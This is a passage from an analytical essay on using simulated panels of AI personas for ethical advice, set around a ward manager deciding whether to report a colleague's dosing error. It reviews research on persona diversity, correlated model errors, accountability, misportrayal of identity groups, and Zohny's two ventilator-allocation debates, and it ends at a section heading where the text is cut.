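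The models' ten most common values accounted for 81.6% of their value mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Nine of the ten most common values were the same in both lists, but other values seldom appeared in the models' answers. People raised some values more often than the models did, including inclusivity, communication and child welfare.

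The comparison is between many people and many answers from a model. It suggests that another person would add more values to the list than another answer from the same model would, but it doesn't show that one person considers more values than one model answer includes. A single Reddit comment may mention only one or two. Some of the difference could also come from the wording of the posts, since the human commenters read the originals and the models read versions that GPT-4o-mini had reworded.

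Russo and colleagues tried three ways to bring the models' verdicts closer to people's. They compared the proportion of "acceptable" verdicts from people and from models, and for the plain GPT models the gap averaged about 25 percentage points. Giving the models personas with an age and a gender widened the gap slightly, as did personas based on commenters' Reddit activity. Using a group of different models reduced it to 22 points.

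The third method worked much better. For each answer, the researchers gave the model a few values and a weight for each, chosen at random according to how often people mentioned them when discussing similar topics. The gap fell to 8 points, and the share of the ten most common values fell from 81.6% to 51.3%. The values came from comments in the same dataset, which made it easier to match the people in it. The gap didn't shrink when the researchers instead used the broad categories of Moral Foundations Theory, such as care, fairness and loyalty.

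This result is awkward for a panel made up of moral theories, since "deontologist" is also a broad category. A role like "someone who thinks the patient should hear about this from the nurse who made the mistake" is much more specific. A panel with a few such roles might cover more of what people care about, although matching the opinions of Reddit users is not the same as giving good advice.

### Asking the same person twice

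People have a similar problem when they try to get a second opinion from themselves. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people to estimate facts about the world and later to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be more accurate than either guess alone, and the improvement was larger when the guesses were three weeks apart. Even then, averaging with another person's guess helped more.

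Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig tried to make the second guess more useful in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (2009). They told some participants to assume their first guess was wrong, think about why, and make another guess on that basis. This worked better than just asking again, but another person's guess was still better.

The variance formula helps explain these results. The average of two equally accurate guesses has variance σ²(1 + r)/2, where σ² is the variance of each guess and r is the correlation between them. For illustration, if r is 0.8 between one person's two guesses, averaging them leaves 90% of the original variance, while an r of 0.2 between two people's guesses leaves 60%. Averaging also can't remove a bias that both guesses share, such as a habit of estimating too high.

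A separate-call panel is a bit like Herzog and Hertwig's instruction, because each role gives the model a reason to start from different assumptions. This comparison suggests that a panel would help somewhat, but less than a real colleague with a different background. The comparison is limited because both studies used factual estimates that the researchers could average and check, and the manager can't average "report" and "do not report".

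### Using the panel as a list

Defenders who claim only that a panel gives the manager a better list of considerations can accept most of this, because a list doesn't need independent votes. If four personas' answers repeat each other and the fifth adds the question of whether anyone has told the patient, the panel is useful, even if its five votes count as little more than one.

*More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) provides good evidence for this reply. The study used seven models and 100 open-ended questions from real users, including value-laden questions and requests for personal advice. Yao varied how much detail the prompt gave about each persona, from none, to a one-sentence occupation, to a detailed profile with a biography of about 150 words. Another model extracted the separate opinions from the answers, and software measured how much they differed.

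The one-sentence occupation produced most of the gain. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location didn't consistently help, and on three models it made the opinions less varied. Telling the models to "consider diverse perspectives" had almost no effect. Adding more personas worked better than adding detail about them. When Yao divided 20 personas into four groups of five, 59% to 82% of the kinds of opinion in each group were missing from the others. Some of that is noise, because about 30% went unmatched even between random halves of the answers without personas.

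Cooper and Velásquez found that one sentence asking for every relevant perspective was enough to make a model mention more of the people affected. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Yao's finding, because Cooper and Velásquez counted the parties mentioned in a single answer, while Yao measured how much a whole set of answers differed. An instruction to be broad could make each answer more complete and still produce 20 similar overviews. That suggests using the instruction when the ward manager wants a single answer, and roles when they want several separate ones.

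Yao also compared three ways of running the personas. In the first, each persona answered once in a separate call. In the second, each persona answered and was then asked twice, "What else do you think about this topic?" In the third, five personas answered and then discussed the question for two more rounds. The table shows how many more kinds of opinion appeared with the most detailed personas than without personas, after adjusting for the number of opinions.

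| Set-up | Increase in kinds of opinion |
|---|---|
| Separate single answers | 46% |
| Separate conversations with follow-up questions | 82% |
| Five-persona discussion | 15% |

Discussion seems to have removed much of the variety that the personas introduced, but it also produced some kinds of opinion that the follow-up conversations did not. After allowing for chance, about half of the kinds of opinion in each were missing from the other. A manager who wants a long list of opinions could first question each persona separately, before it sees the others' answers, and then run a discussion.

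Yao's personas were people with ordinary jobs, not moral experts, and the measure counts different opinions regardless of quality. An irrelevant opinion can score well because it differs so much from the others. The study still supports the claim that roles can bring out material that repeated plain answers leave out. That is a reason to use the panel to list opinions, but it doesn't make five matching recommendations any stronger. Many panel prompts, including the second illustration, ask for a single recommendation from the whole group, which encourages the manager to treat the list as a vote.

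### Panels made from different models

The manager could also send each role to a different company's model, so that one network doesn't write everything. This seems to help a little. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, used 21 combinations of models and prompts and found an average error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The panel was more accurate than any single judge, but by Kish's formula its 21 votes were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

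Kohli found less benefit from mixing model families. He tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about how two sentences are related, with each model giving single answers without a persona. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine models counted as only 2.18 independent judges. Pairs of models from the same company were only slightly more correlated than other pairs. The majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would count as between four and six independent judges, depending on the dataset. Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made their errors more correlated, which is discouraging for panels because they consist mostly of written reasoning.

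Newer models are more accurate, but they may be no more independent. Hossain and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better answer in each of a series of pairs. On a general dataset, their average accuracy was 92%, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, which made the three models equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. On a dataset about the safety of answers, the models were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

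Adding five small, weaker open-weight models to six frontier models made the panel more independent, raising the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83 on the general dataset. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On the safety dataset, the mixed panel had the best majority of any group, at 71.3%. So a manager who adds a weaker model may get a more independent opinion that is also more likely to be wrong.

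Unlike these studies, *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (Neuman, Coleman and Shah, 2025) used moral dilemmas. The researchers asked models from eight developers about five classic ones, including the trolley problem. The models gave single answers without expert roles, and the researchers didn't mark the answers right or wrong. The judgements were broadly similar and usually stressed fairness and reducing harm. The models differed more in how readily they chose an option and how much weight they gave to rules, outcomes and the duties of particular roles. A mixed panel might therefore give the manager more varied reasons but not very different advice.

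Russo and colleagues' results with a group of different models support the same conclusion. The group matched people's verdicts better than any single model did, but it still differed from people by about 30 percentage points on the dilemmas that divided them most. People were almost evenly split on these dilemmas, while the models tended to settle on one verdict, usually that the behaviour was acceptable.

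A mixed panel may be more informative when its members disagree than when they agree. In Kohli's study, the nine models were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 questions and wrong on about 9% of those. Independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong when unanimous. On the questions where at least one model disagreed, the majority was wrong 37% of the time. The manager has good reason to look more closely at the dosing error if the panel splits, but much less reason to stop looking if it is unanimous.

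## The view that an ethical decision needs a person who answers for it

Some people would object if the ward manager simply followed the five personas' vote, because none of the five could answer for the decision afterwards. They would object even if the personas made their mistakes independently and all five recommended the right course. Unlike the worry about correlated errors, this objection would still apply if the model were perfectly accurate.

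It usually runs together four claims:

- Other people can hold a person responsible for a decision.
- A person has something at stake in it.
- A person knows particulars that never reached the prompt, and can go and find out more.
- The people whom a decision affects have a claim to reasons from someone who holds them.

How much each claim matters depends on whether the panel makes the decision, because the manager has resolved in advance to follow its vote, or only advises a manager who reads the discussion and then decides.

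### Responsibility and stake

If the manager reports the error and the hospital treats the colleague unfairly, the colleague can complain about the manager and the hospital can demand an explanation from the manager, but nobody can do either with a simulated deontologist. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘If you’re boring, it’s good to know that you’re being boring.’*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz made a similar point at a Harvard event in 2026. She said that putting a medical chatbot in charge makes it much harder to hold anyone accountable for what goes wrong.

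A manager who obeys the vote is still responsible, though. The manager wrote the prompt, picked the roles and chose to follow the result, so the hospital would be right to blame the manager for a bad outcome. But the manager would have very little to say in reply. Saying "Four of the five personas voted for it" would explain where the verdict came from without giving any reason to report the nurse. This is a strong objection to letting a panel decide, but hardly one to letting it advise, provided that people still hold the manager responsible for decisions made with its advice.

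There is some evidence that people still hold a decision-maker responsible for following an AI's advice. In an experiment described in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants divided responsibility between a decision-maker and an adviser, on a scale where 50 meant an equal split and higher numbers put more on the adviser. When decision-makers followed selfish advice, the average was 37.8 if a human had written the advice and 35.7 if an AI had, so participants assigned most of the responsibility to the decision-maker in both cases. They also punished decision-makers no less for following a human than for following an AI. The adviser was not a panel, and the experiment measured whom people blame, which may differ from who deserves blame.

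The claim about stake is weaker. A persona loses nothing if the colleague resigns. Having something to lose can make a person more careful, but it can also make them biased. The manager may be the colleague's friend, or may worry that a report will make the ward look badly run. Judges withdraw from cases that involve their relatives for a similar reason. It seems right that whoever decides should care what happens to the patient and the colleague, which is some reason not to let a panel decide. But having no stake may be an advantage if the panel only advises.

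### What never reached the prompt

The prompts in the illustrations describe the error in two sentences and omit that the two vials look almost the same, that the colleague was on a third double shift, and that the patient's daughter has already asked about an extra blood test. The manager might know some of this but not think to type it, and could learn the rest by walking down the corridor. In *AIMED*, a philosophical account of when AI may assist ethical deliberation, Rivelli (2025) calls a related problem the "Ought-Is gap". He argues that turning a general norm into a particular action takes situational judgement, which must come from people who take part in the situation.

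This problem affects advice as well as decisions, since a panel that has read only two sentences about a case can argue well for a course that makes no sense on this ward. The manager can reduce the problem by asking each persona to name a fact that would change its view, and then checking it. Software with access to the drug chart and the staff rota could look up some of these facts itself. The claim about local knowledge therefore depends partly on the limits of today's tools, but the claim about responsibility doesn't, because access to more records wouldn't make the software answerable for anything. It also wouldn't help with facts that no one has recorded, such as the colleague going quiet when someone mentions the double shift.

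### Reasons that somebody holds

After the report, the colleague may ask the manager, "Why did you do it?" A copy of the panel's discussion would be a poor answer, even if every argument in it were good. Rivelli's explanation is that a language model can display an argument, but only a human can assert one, which requires endorsing it and taking responsibility for its truth and relevance. He compares model text that nobody has asserted to a found object.

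An obvious reply is that a good argument is good whoever wrote it. If the care ethicist persona points out that the patient will wonder about the extra monitoring, that is relevant whether or not anyone has endorsed it. Rivelli answers that he is talking about where a reason gets its authority, not about the quality of the text. That is a fair answer to the colleague's question, but he also says that a model's output has no independent justificatory weight at all, which is harder to accept. People reasonably give some weight to a warning from drug-interaction software before they have worked out the pharmacology themselves. If a panel had a good record of spotting overlooked considerations, its output could be evidence in the same way.

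Real committees also complicate the claim, since a chair sometimes has to defend a decision she voted against. A colleague who questions the decision can still ask the members who supported it. A simulated panel has no such members, so if a manager only passes on its verdict, the colleague has no one to ask. If the panel only advised, the manager can answer for the decision if they accept some of the panel's reasons and can defend them without the transcript.

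### Who speaks for the patient

Some simulated panels include a patient or, like one of Zohny's panels on intensive care, a disability-rights advocate. A real advocate usually speaks for an organisation or community whose members can brief, contradict or replace them. Nobody authorised the simulated advocate, and the people it describes will probably never learn what it said, so they can't object to the portrayal. The persona can't object on their behalf either. *Justice After Identity* (2026) calls synthetic representation without voice or accountability "technocratic ventriloquism", but accepts using such personas to anticipate objections.

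The portrayal may also be wrong in a predictable direction. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, compared answers from four models with answers from 3,200 people. Each model answer took the perspective of one of 16 identities, and the study did not use panels. For each identity, the researchers collected answers from members of the group and from outsiders who tried to imagine the group's views, then used six measures to see which the models resembled more.

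The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 18 of 24 comparisons when the question was what it is like to have impaired vision in America, and in 27 of 48 on political questions. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border. The result for White personas on the question about daily life was even worse, at 23 of 24, so the problem isn't limited to marginalised groups. The problem did not appear in more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

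Wang and colleagues think this happens because people seldom state their identity when they write online, so a text that names a group is often written by someone outside it. A simulated patient may therefore sound like a nurse's idea of a patient. The researchers illustrate why this matters with autism, for which relatives and carers have often pressed for medical treatment, while autistic people themselves have preferred accommodations and less stigma. The models' answers were also less varied than people's on nearly every measure. When the researchers raised GPT-4's randomness setting, its text became incoherent before it became as varied as the human answers.

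All four models date from 2023. Wang and colleagues expect newer models to have the same problems if companies train them the same way, but this is an inference from the training method. More recent work gives some reason for caution about disability in particular. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) cites a study by Panda and colleagues in which models produced more stereotypes and factual errors when queries mentioned disability than when they were neutral.

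Wang and colleagues found that demographic identities were unnecessary for a manager who only wants a longer list of considerations. Personas with random personal details, political leanings or star signs produced at least as many distinct answers. The researchers consider this use easier to justify than replacing people, and they suggest avoiding sensitive identities where something else would work as well.

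*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), which examines when models can estimate a group's views better than human annotators can, warns that legitimacy in high-stakes settings often requires the affected people to take part. An accurate poll of the patients on a ward would not replace asking one of them for consent, and neither would a perfect simulation.

In the case of the dosing error, the manager can't ask the patient "Would you want to know about a mistake in your care?" without hinting that one happened. Apart from a patient representative at the hospital or people who have been through something similar, a simulated patient might then be the only source of a patient's view before the decision. The simulation could reasonably prompt the manager to think about disclosure, but it couldn't waive the real patient's claim to be told, however convincingly it wrote that it would rather not know.

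### The case for an artificial adviser

Several philosophers think this view overstates how well a lone human decides. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, argue that people overlook relevant information, fail to apply their own principles and fail to act on their own judgements. Someone who fears an outcome tends to think it more likely than it is, and racial bias can distort the judgements of people who sincerely believe in equality. A tired manager who likes the colleague might similarly underestimate the chance of a repeat.

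The adviser that Giubilini and Savulescu proposed, years before ChatGPT, was hypothetical software. The user would supply moral principles, or the software would work them out by asking questions. It would then gather the facts and rank the options by how well they fit those principles, so its advice would have the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". It would have no interests or emotions, and it would give the same advice whenever the principles and the relevant facts were the same. The user could always ignore the advice. If it seemed wrong, the user would have to reconsider either the principle behind it or the intuition that it was wrong, which Giubilini and Savulescu count as a benefit.

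The argument supports getting advice, but only part of it supports a panel. The five roles in the second illustration don't apply the manager's own principles, and a second run may produce different advice from the same facts. But Giubilini and Savulescu also want people to test their outlook against rival moral theories, and a panel of theories makes that easy. They also concede that if approving of an action partly consists in having a certain emotion towards it, the software can't approve of it for the user, which brings them closer to Rivelli.

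Their critics mostly worry about how advice affects the person who takes it. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, discuss the risk that people lose moral skill by relying on machines for advice. They argue that an adviser improves people's motivation by inspiring them to act well, not by merely telling them how to act. The manager could remain formally responsible for every decision and still get worse at making them. People may also follow the advice too readily, since *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that the chatbot's advice influenced users even when it came without an argument.

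### Conditions for legitimate assistance

If advice is acceptable in principle, the manager still needs to know what keeps it from becoming the decision. Rivelli proposes five conditions:

1. Identifiable people write and endorse the decisive moral premises and the final justification.
2. The AI helps only to find and draft options, and its output adds no weight of its own to the justification.
3. Before anyone tries to justify a proposal, it takes the form of a clear, step-by-step procedure that people can check.
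4. People debate the proposal without the AI and decide whether to accept, amend or reject it. They record every reason and any dissent, along with who gave it.
5. People monitor the results, and revise or withdraw the procedure if it doesn't work as they expected.

He bases these partly on the argument that no amount of data about what people believe can determine what one ought to do, so a human has to supply the moral premises. The argument doesn't show that this human must be the user, because a company's staff already made moral choices when they trained the model, as the research on its default stance suggests. But the staff don't know this patient or this ward, which is a good reason for the manager to write down a premise instead of silently accepting theirs.

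The second illustration does badly on the first two conditions. It contains no moral premise from the manager, and it asks for one recommendation from the whole panel, which the manager could easily treat as a reason in itself. A different prompt would do better:

Illustration 4, a panel that only proposes options:

> A colleague on my ward gave a patient the wrong dose of a drug, but the patient wasn't harmed. I start from the principle that the patient has a right to know. A consequentialist, a care ethicist and an experienced ward nurse should each propose a different step-by-step way to handle this. Each should say what my colleague would lose by it and which missing fact could change the plan. I don't want a recommendation.

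This prompt supplies a premise, limits the model to finding options and asks for procedures that somebody can check. No wording can satisfy the remaining conditions, because they are about what people do after the chat. Rivelli also wants a proposal to be verified by people who didn't work on it with the model. A manager alone at the end of a night shift can't arrange that, but could ask the manager of another ward to read the three options and argue about them. Following up is easier. The manager can't take back a report, but can check a few months later whether staff have become more reluctant to admit mistakes.

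The conditions suit hospital policy better than a single incident, since Rivelli has committees and public institutions in mind. He takes seriously the objection that a committee will engage in "authority laundering", his term for rubber-stamping what the AI proposes. His safeguards are competing proposals, the step-by-step format and the duty to write an independent justification, which are sensible, but he offers no experiment to show that they work. The duty to write a justification looks particularly easy to evade, because the manager can paste the care ethicist's paragraph into the incident form and sign it, and later readers would take the reasons to be the manager's own.

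### Starting from real opinions

A language model can also help a group of real people find common ground. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system for this, the Habermas Machine, with 5,734 participants. Participants in small groups each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each participant would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings and returned the top statements. Participants ranked these, wrote critiques of the winner, ranked revised statements, and then chose between the original and revised winners.

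Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided afterwards. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), an essay about the system, presents the system's output as a proposal that participants can criticise, refine or reject.

A simulated panel can produce a similar-looking statement, but no person holds the opinions in it. If the synthesis leaves out the care ethicist's point, there is no care ethicist to object, whereas a participant in the Habermas Machine can object to an omission in a critique. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* reports that minority opinions received more than their proportional weight after the system processed the critiques.

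The Habermas Machine does contain a simulation, since it predicts people's votes before they cast them. The predictions can be wrong, perhaps more often for people who write in non-standard English, so the essay suggests letting participants see and correct them. Participants also never talk to one another directly, so they don't have to give each other reasons face to face. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes further criticism, including Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with the kind of deliberation Habermas had in mind. The review also says that participants' endorsement isn't enough, and that they must be able to trace, contest and reshape how the system represents them.

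On the ward, the manager could ask two nurses and a patient representative to write a paragraph each, remove names and other identifying details, and have a model draft a statement that they could all amend. This would take longer than writing a panel prompt, and the manager would still have to make the decision.

The manager should probably ask the nurses about this particular error, even if AI agents that already know their views could save them time. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform on which agents interview their users and then deliberate for them. Users can correct or withdraw anything their agent has said, and these agents have the authorisation that a simulated patient lacks. Even so, opinions in the same deliberation were more alike when the agents wrote from memory (average similarity 0.745) than when they first interviewed the user on the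 topic (0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same phrase. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews.

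## Does the choice of panel members decide the outcome?

If the ward manager replaces the virtue ethicist with a hospital lawyer and the recommendation changes, the lawyer may have caused the change, or it may have happened by chance. The same doubt applies to the two debates that Zohny ran with ADEPT. They are still worth describing in detail because few people have tested the effect of changing the members of a simulated ethics panel.

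### Two debates about ventilators

In the case that Zohny gave both panels, a hospital has 32 ventilators and 58 patients who need one. The panels had to choose among the same four rules:

1. Give ventilators to the patients most likely to survive, review them every 48 hours, and move a ventilator to someone else if a patient's outlook becomes much worse.
2. Rank patients by their chance of survival, and break ties with a lottery that slightly favours people from deprived areas and health service staff.
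3. Allocate the ventilators once, by chance of survival, and withdraw one only if treatment becomes futile.
4. Follow the first rule, but give essential workers extra points.

Every persona ran on OpenAI's o3 model at a temperature of 0.7. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable ones more often. Each persona's text file also contained a reading list. The personas made opening statements and rebuttals, then voted by secret ballot.

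Four personas took part in both debates. For Debate 2, Zohny replaced the other two, a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist, with a deontologist and a legal adviser. The table shows the votes that Zohny published on the Uehiro Oxford Institute's blog.

| Persona | Debate 1 | Debate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care nurse | Option 1 | Option 2 |
| Consequentialist | Option 1 | Option 2 |
| Virtue ethicist | Option 2 | Option 3 |
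| Disability-rights advocate | Option 2 | Option 2 |
| Catholic bioethicist | Option 2 | absent |
| Care ethicist | Option 2 | absent |
| Deontologist | absent | Option 3 |
| Legal adviser | absent | Option 2 |
| Result | Option 2, by 4 to 2 | Option 2, by 4 to 2 |

In the abstract, Zohny writes that the new members changed the final positions of four continuing personas. Only three of them voted differently, because the disability-rights advocate chose Option 2 both times. The abstract also presents the debates as evidence that the choice of perspectives "can materially change the outcome". The same policy won both times, so the debates support that claim only if the outcome includes who voted for what and why.

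Still, the 4 to 2 majority in Debate 2 was less secure than it looks. If the virtue ethicist had moved to Option 3 while the nurse and the consequentialist had stayed with Option 1, then Options 1, 2 and 3 would have had two votes each.

### What the panels chose

Zohny's abstract describes the winning policy as a lottery weighted for clinical need and fairness, but the lottery in Option 2 only breaks ties. With 32 ventilators, a tie matters only if it includes both the 32nd and 33rd patients in the ranking. If the patients in places 30 to 35 had the same score, six people would draw lots for the last three ventilators. If all 58 patients had different scores, there would be no lottery, and the ventilators would go to the same people as under a simple ranking. In Debate 1, the disability-rights advocate worried about hidden bias in the survival scores. A tie-break does very little about that,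 because a patient with an unfairly low score would usually rank lower instead of tying.

Option 2, the winning policy, doesn't mention taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another, though the abstract also stresses that the policy avoids this. Options 1 and 4 allow withdrawal, and Option 3 forbids it except when treatment is futile. The personas seem to have assumed that Option 2 forbids it, and much of the debate depended on this assumption. The Catholic bioethicist objected that active withdrawal was too close to intentional killing, and the legal adviser argued that Options 1 and 4 might be unlawful. Neither objection favours Option 2 over Option 1 unless Option 2 rules out withdrawal.

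A hospital that adopted Option 2 would have to decide whether it allows withdrawal the first time a ventilated patient got worse. A researcher could test how much this ambiguity affected the vote by adding a sentence to Option 2 that explicitly allows withdrawal and rerunning the same panels. If Option 2 lost its majority, the wording of the ballot would have affected the result more than replacing two members did.

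### The consequentialist's two calculations

In Debate 1, the consequentialist calculated that moving ventilators between patients would leave more survivors, and voted for Option 1. In Debate 2, it also counted lawsuits, public trust and moral injury (the lasting distress of staff who have to remove a ventilator against their conscience), and voted for Option 2. It didn't explain how it had arrived at the gains in public trust.

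A consequentialist can count all of these. If the legal adviser showed that withdrawals would lead to lawsuits and keep frightened patients away from hospitals, the consequentialist should change their vote. The problem is the missing explanation. Suppose, for illustration, that Option 1 would save three more patients than Option 2. The consequentialist should then choose Option 2 only if the harm from withdrawals is worse than three deaths. Without evidence about the size of that harm, the model can pick a figure that supports either vote and still sound like a consequentialist.

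It is also unclear whether the vote depended on having a legal adviser or on having legal information. One could test this by adding the adviser's main points to the case description and giving it to the panel from Debate 1. If the consequentialist then chose Option 2, the information alone would have had the same effect as adding the adviser.

Zohny reports on the Uehiro Oxford Institute's blog that personas in the debates sometimes cited studies that don't exist or gave unreliable figures for quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines length and quality of life. Such errors can spread between personas. For example, the nurse could base a rebuttal on a study that the care ethicist made up in an opening statement.

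The legal argument needs the same caution. According to Zohny, the nurse switched to Option 2 after the legal adviser explained the possible consequences of withdrawal under UK law and Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. A hospital would want a real lawyer to check that explanation before it influenced anyone's vote. Zohny suggests giving the personas access to a legal database or web search. This should reduce false citations, but it wouldn't settle how the consequentialist should weigh public trust against lives.

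### How much could have been chance

The nurses in Debates 1 and 2 were generated from the same file but voted differently. The nurse in Debate 2 had no memory of Debate 1, and each debate had only one ballot, so the votes came from two separate nurses rather than from one nurse before and after hearing the legal adviser. Zohny ran each panel once, and a second run of Debate 1 with the same six members might also have produced different votes.

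Let q be the probability that a persona votes differently in two runs of the same panel. If the four continuing personas vary independently, the probability that at least three of them vote differently is

4q³(1 − q) + q⁴.

| Chance that one persona's vote differs (q) | Chance that at least three of four differ |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 3% |
| 40% | 18% |
| 50% | 31% |

The new members are a much better explanation than chance if q is 10%, but chance is a plausible explanation too if q is 40%. Personas in a debate also read one another's speeches, so their votes may change together, which would make three changes at once more likely than the table suggests. Zohny didn't measure q, and research on other systems gives very different estimates.

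The lowest estimates of how often a model changes its answer when asked again come from single answers without discussion. In *What Does the AI Doctor Value?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, in the role of an experienced physician, to choose between two recommendations in 50 medical dilemmas. They asked every question ten times at a temperature of 1.0. For the median model, at least nine of the ten answers agreed in 82% of the dilemmas. When they repeated the original questions to three leading models, about 3% of the decisions changed. If ADEPT's personas were that consistent, three changed votes would almost certainly not be due to chance.

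Other systems vary more between runs. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave agents the personas of Korean citizens and asked for their views on national policy. When they asked again without any discussion, 16% of the main model's answers changed, and the figure ranged from 5% to 30% across six models. In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) simulated a spinal surgery department in which one agent chaired the discussion and made the decision. When the chair had no persona, the first two runs led to different decisions in 40% of cases, although the clinical reports were identical.

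Discussion itself may be part of the reason. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026), committees of five agents discussed policy for 20 rounds. Committees that used commercial models gave different results on repeated runs even at a temperature of 0. The researchers also built a version in which exact repeats gave identical results. Changing the scenario's wording or formatting without changing its meaning still often changed the final decision. Decisions were usually less fragile when the agents each made one independent judgement instead of discussing.

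Shimao and colleagues also measured how quickly the committees' average preferences moved apart in repeated runs. On one scenario, their estimates imply that the distance grew by a factor of about 1.5 between rounds 3 and 20 when all five agents used the same model and had no roles, and by about 2.5 when they had roles. But roles reduced the growth in committees made up of different models. ADEPT has only an opening statement and a rebuttal before the vote, so small differences have much less time to grow.

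A single word can make two runs of the same discussion diverge. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) looked for places where a small model assigned almost equal probability to two next tokens, and altered its internal state just before it selected one. They followed 15 of the resulting changes through the rest of a committee discussion. All 15 led to different text, and three led to a different final decision. The researchers chose these cases deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often this happens.

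The amount of variation also depends on the model. In *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), Ersoz had twelve personas from the film *12 Angry Men* debate its murder case, with three runs of each version. When the personas had no assigned starting vote, Llama-4-Scout's jury acquitted in one run and failed to agree in the other two, so a single run could have given either result. GPT-4o's jury did not reach agreement in any of its nine runs.

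Option 2's two wins are also weak evidence that membership doesn't matter, because the panels could have agreed by chance. Suppose the panel in Debate 1 would choose Option 2 in 90% of runs and the panel in Debate 2 in only 50%. Membership would then have a large effect, but both panels would still choose Option 2 in 45% of paired runs.

### A test that separates the members from chance

To find out whether the new members affected the votes, a researcher would have to run each panel many times. It would also help to replace one member at a time, because in Debate 2 the nurse heard a new deontologist as well as a new legal adviser, and no longer heard the Catholic bioethicist or the care ethicist. Together with the four continuing personas, the following panels would cover every combination of the two replacements:

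| Panel | Fifth member | Sixth member |
|---|---|---|
| A (Debate 1) | Catholic bioethicist | Care ethicist |
| B | Deontologist | Care ethicist |
| C | Catholic bioethicist | Legal adviser |
| D (Debate 2) | Deontologist | Legal adviser |
| E (control) | No persona for any of the six | No persona for any of the six |

Comparing A with C shows the effect of replacing the care ethicist with the legal adviser. Comparing B with D shows the effect of the same replacement when the panel includes a deontologist. If the nurse moves to Option 2 in one comparison and not the other, the effect of the legal adviser depends on who else is on the panel.

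Panel E, which has six agents without personas, is necessary because the model may favour Option 2 by default. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) found that the final majority in multi-agent discussions often matched the model's default stance. If Panel E usually chose Option 2, the choice of personas would explain little about which policy won, even if it affected the arguments.

With about 40 runs per panel, the researcher would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the nurse's support for Option 1 from 60% of runs to 30%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% would take nearly 400 runs per panel. If every persona makes one opening statement, one rebuttal and one vote, a run takes 18 requests, so 40 runs of all five panels would take 3,600 requests. A research group could manage that, but a ward manager at the end of a night shift could not.

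The researcher should also hold a ballot before the discussion, to show whether any persona changes its vote during it. A changed vote still wouldn't prove that another member caused the change. Jang and colleagues tested this with a "sealed monologue", in which each agent spoke for three rounds but saw only its own earlier speeches. In five of six models, the average balance of opinion ended up almost the same as in a real exchange. The other agents did have some effect in individual debates, mostly on the question that divided the personas most evenly. A dilemma about ventilators may resemble that question more than the others, so the researcher shouldn't assume that the legal adviser had no influence.

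An easier way to test Zohny's explanation of the nurse's vote would be to take the transcript of Debate 2 up to the ballot and remove the legal adviser's speeches and any replies to them. The nurse could then be asked to vote 40 times with the full transcript and 40 times with the edited one. This would show whether the legal argument affected this nurse in this debate, but not what the other panel members would have said if the adviser had never been there.

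No one appears to have published a replication of the two ADEPT debates. The study by Bai and colleagues comes closest to the design described here, though it concerns surgery rather than moral theories. Seven agents discussed 20 published cases of a spinal cord condition, with three runs per case. The researchers generated the case reports and risk assessments once, reused them every time, and changed only the prompts for the chair and deputy.

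| Chair's persona | Decisions to operate now | Cases where all three runs agreed | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 50% | 25% |
| Consultative | 52% | 40% | 25% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 85% | 81% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 90% | 86% |

This is much stronger evidence than ADEPT's that a persona can change a panel's decision. But the chair made the decision alone, so the effect on a panel with equal votes could be far smaller. The personas also mainly changed when to operate, and surgery remained the plan in at least 88% of decisions under every chair.

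The last column shows why consistency can be misleading. If one decision accounts for 90% of all runs, three runs chosen at random will agree 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 73% of the time, even if the panel's decisions don't depend on the case. The autocratic chair's runs agreed more often largely because it nearly always chose to operate. Bai and colleagues therefore also calculated Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.31 without a persona and 0.20 with the autocratic one. So if a manager's panel recommends reporting in every run, that may only be because its members would recommend it in almost any case.

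### How a user can steer the result

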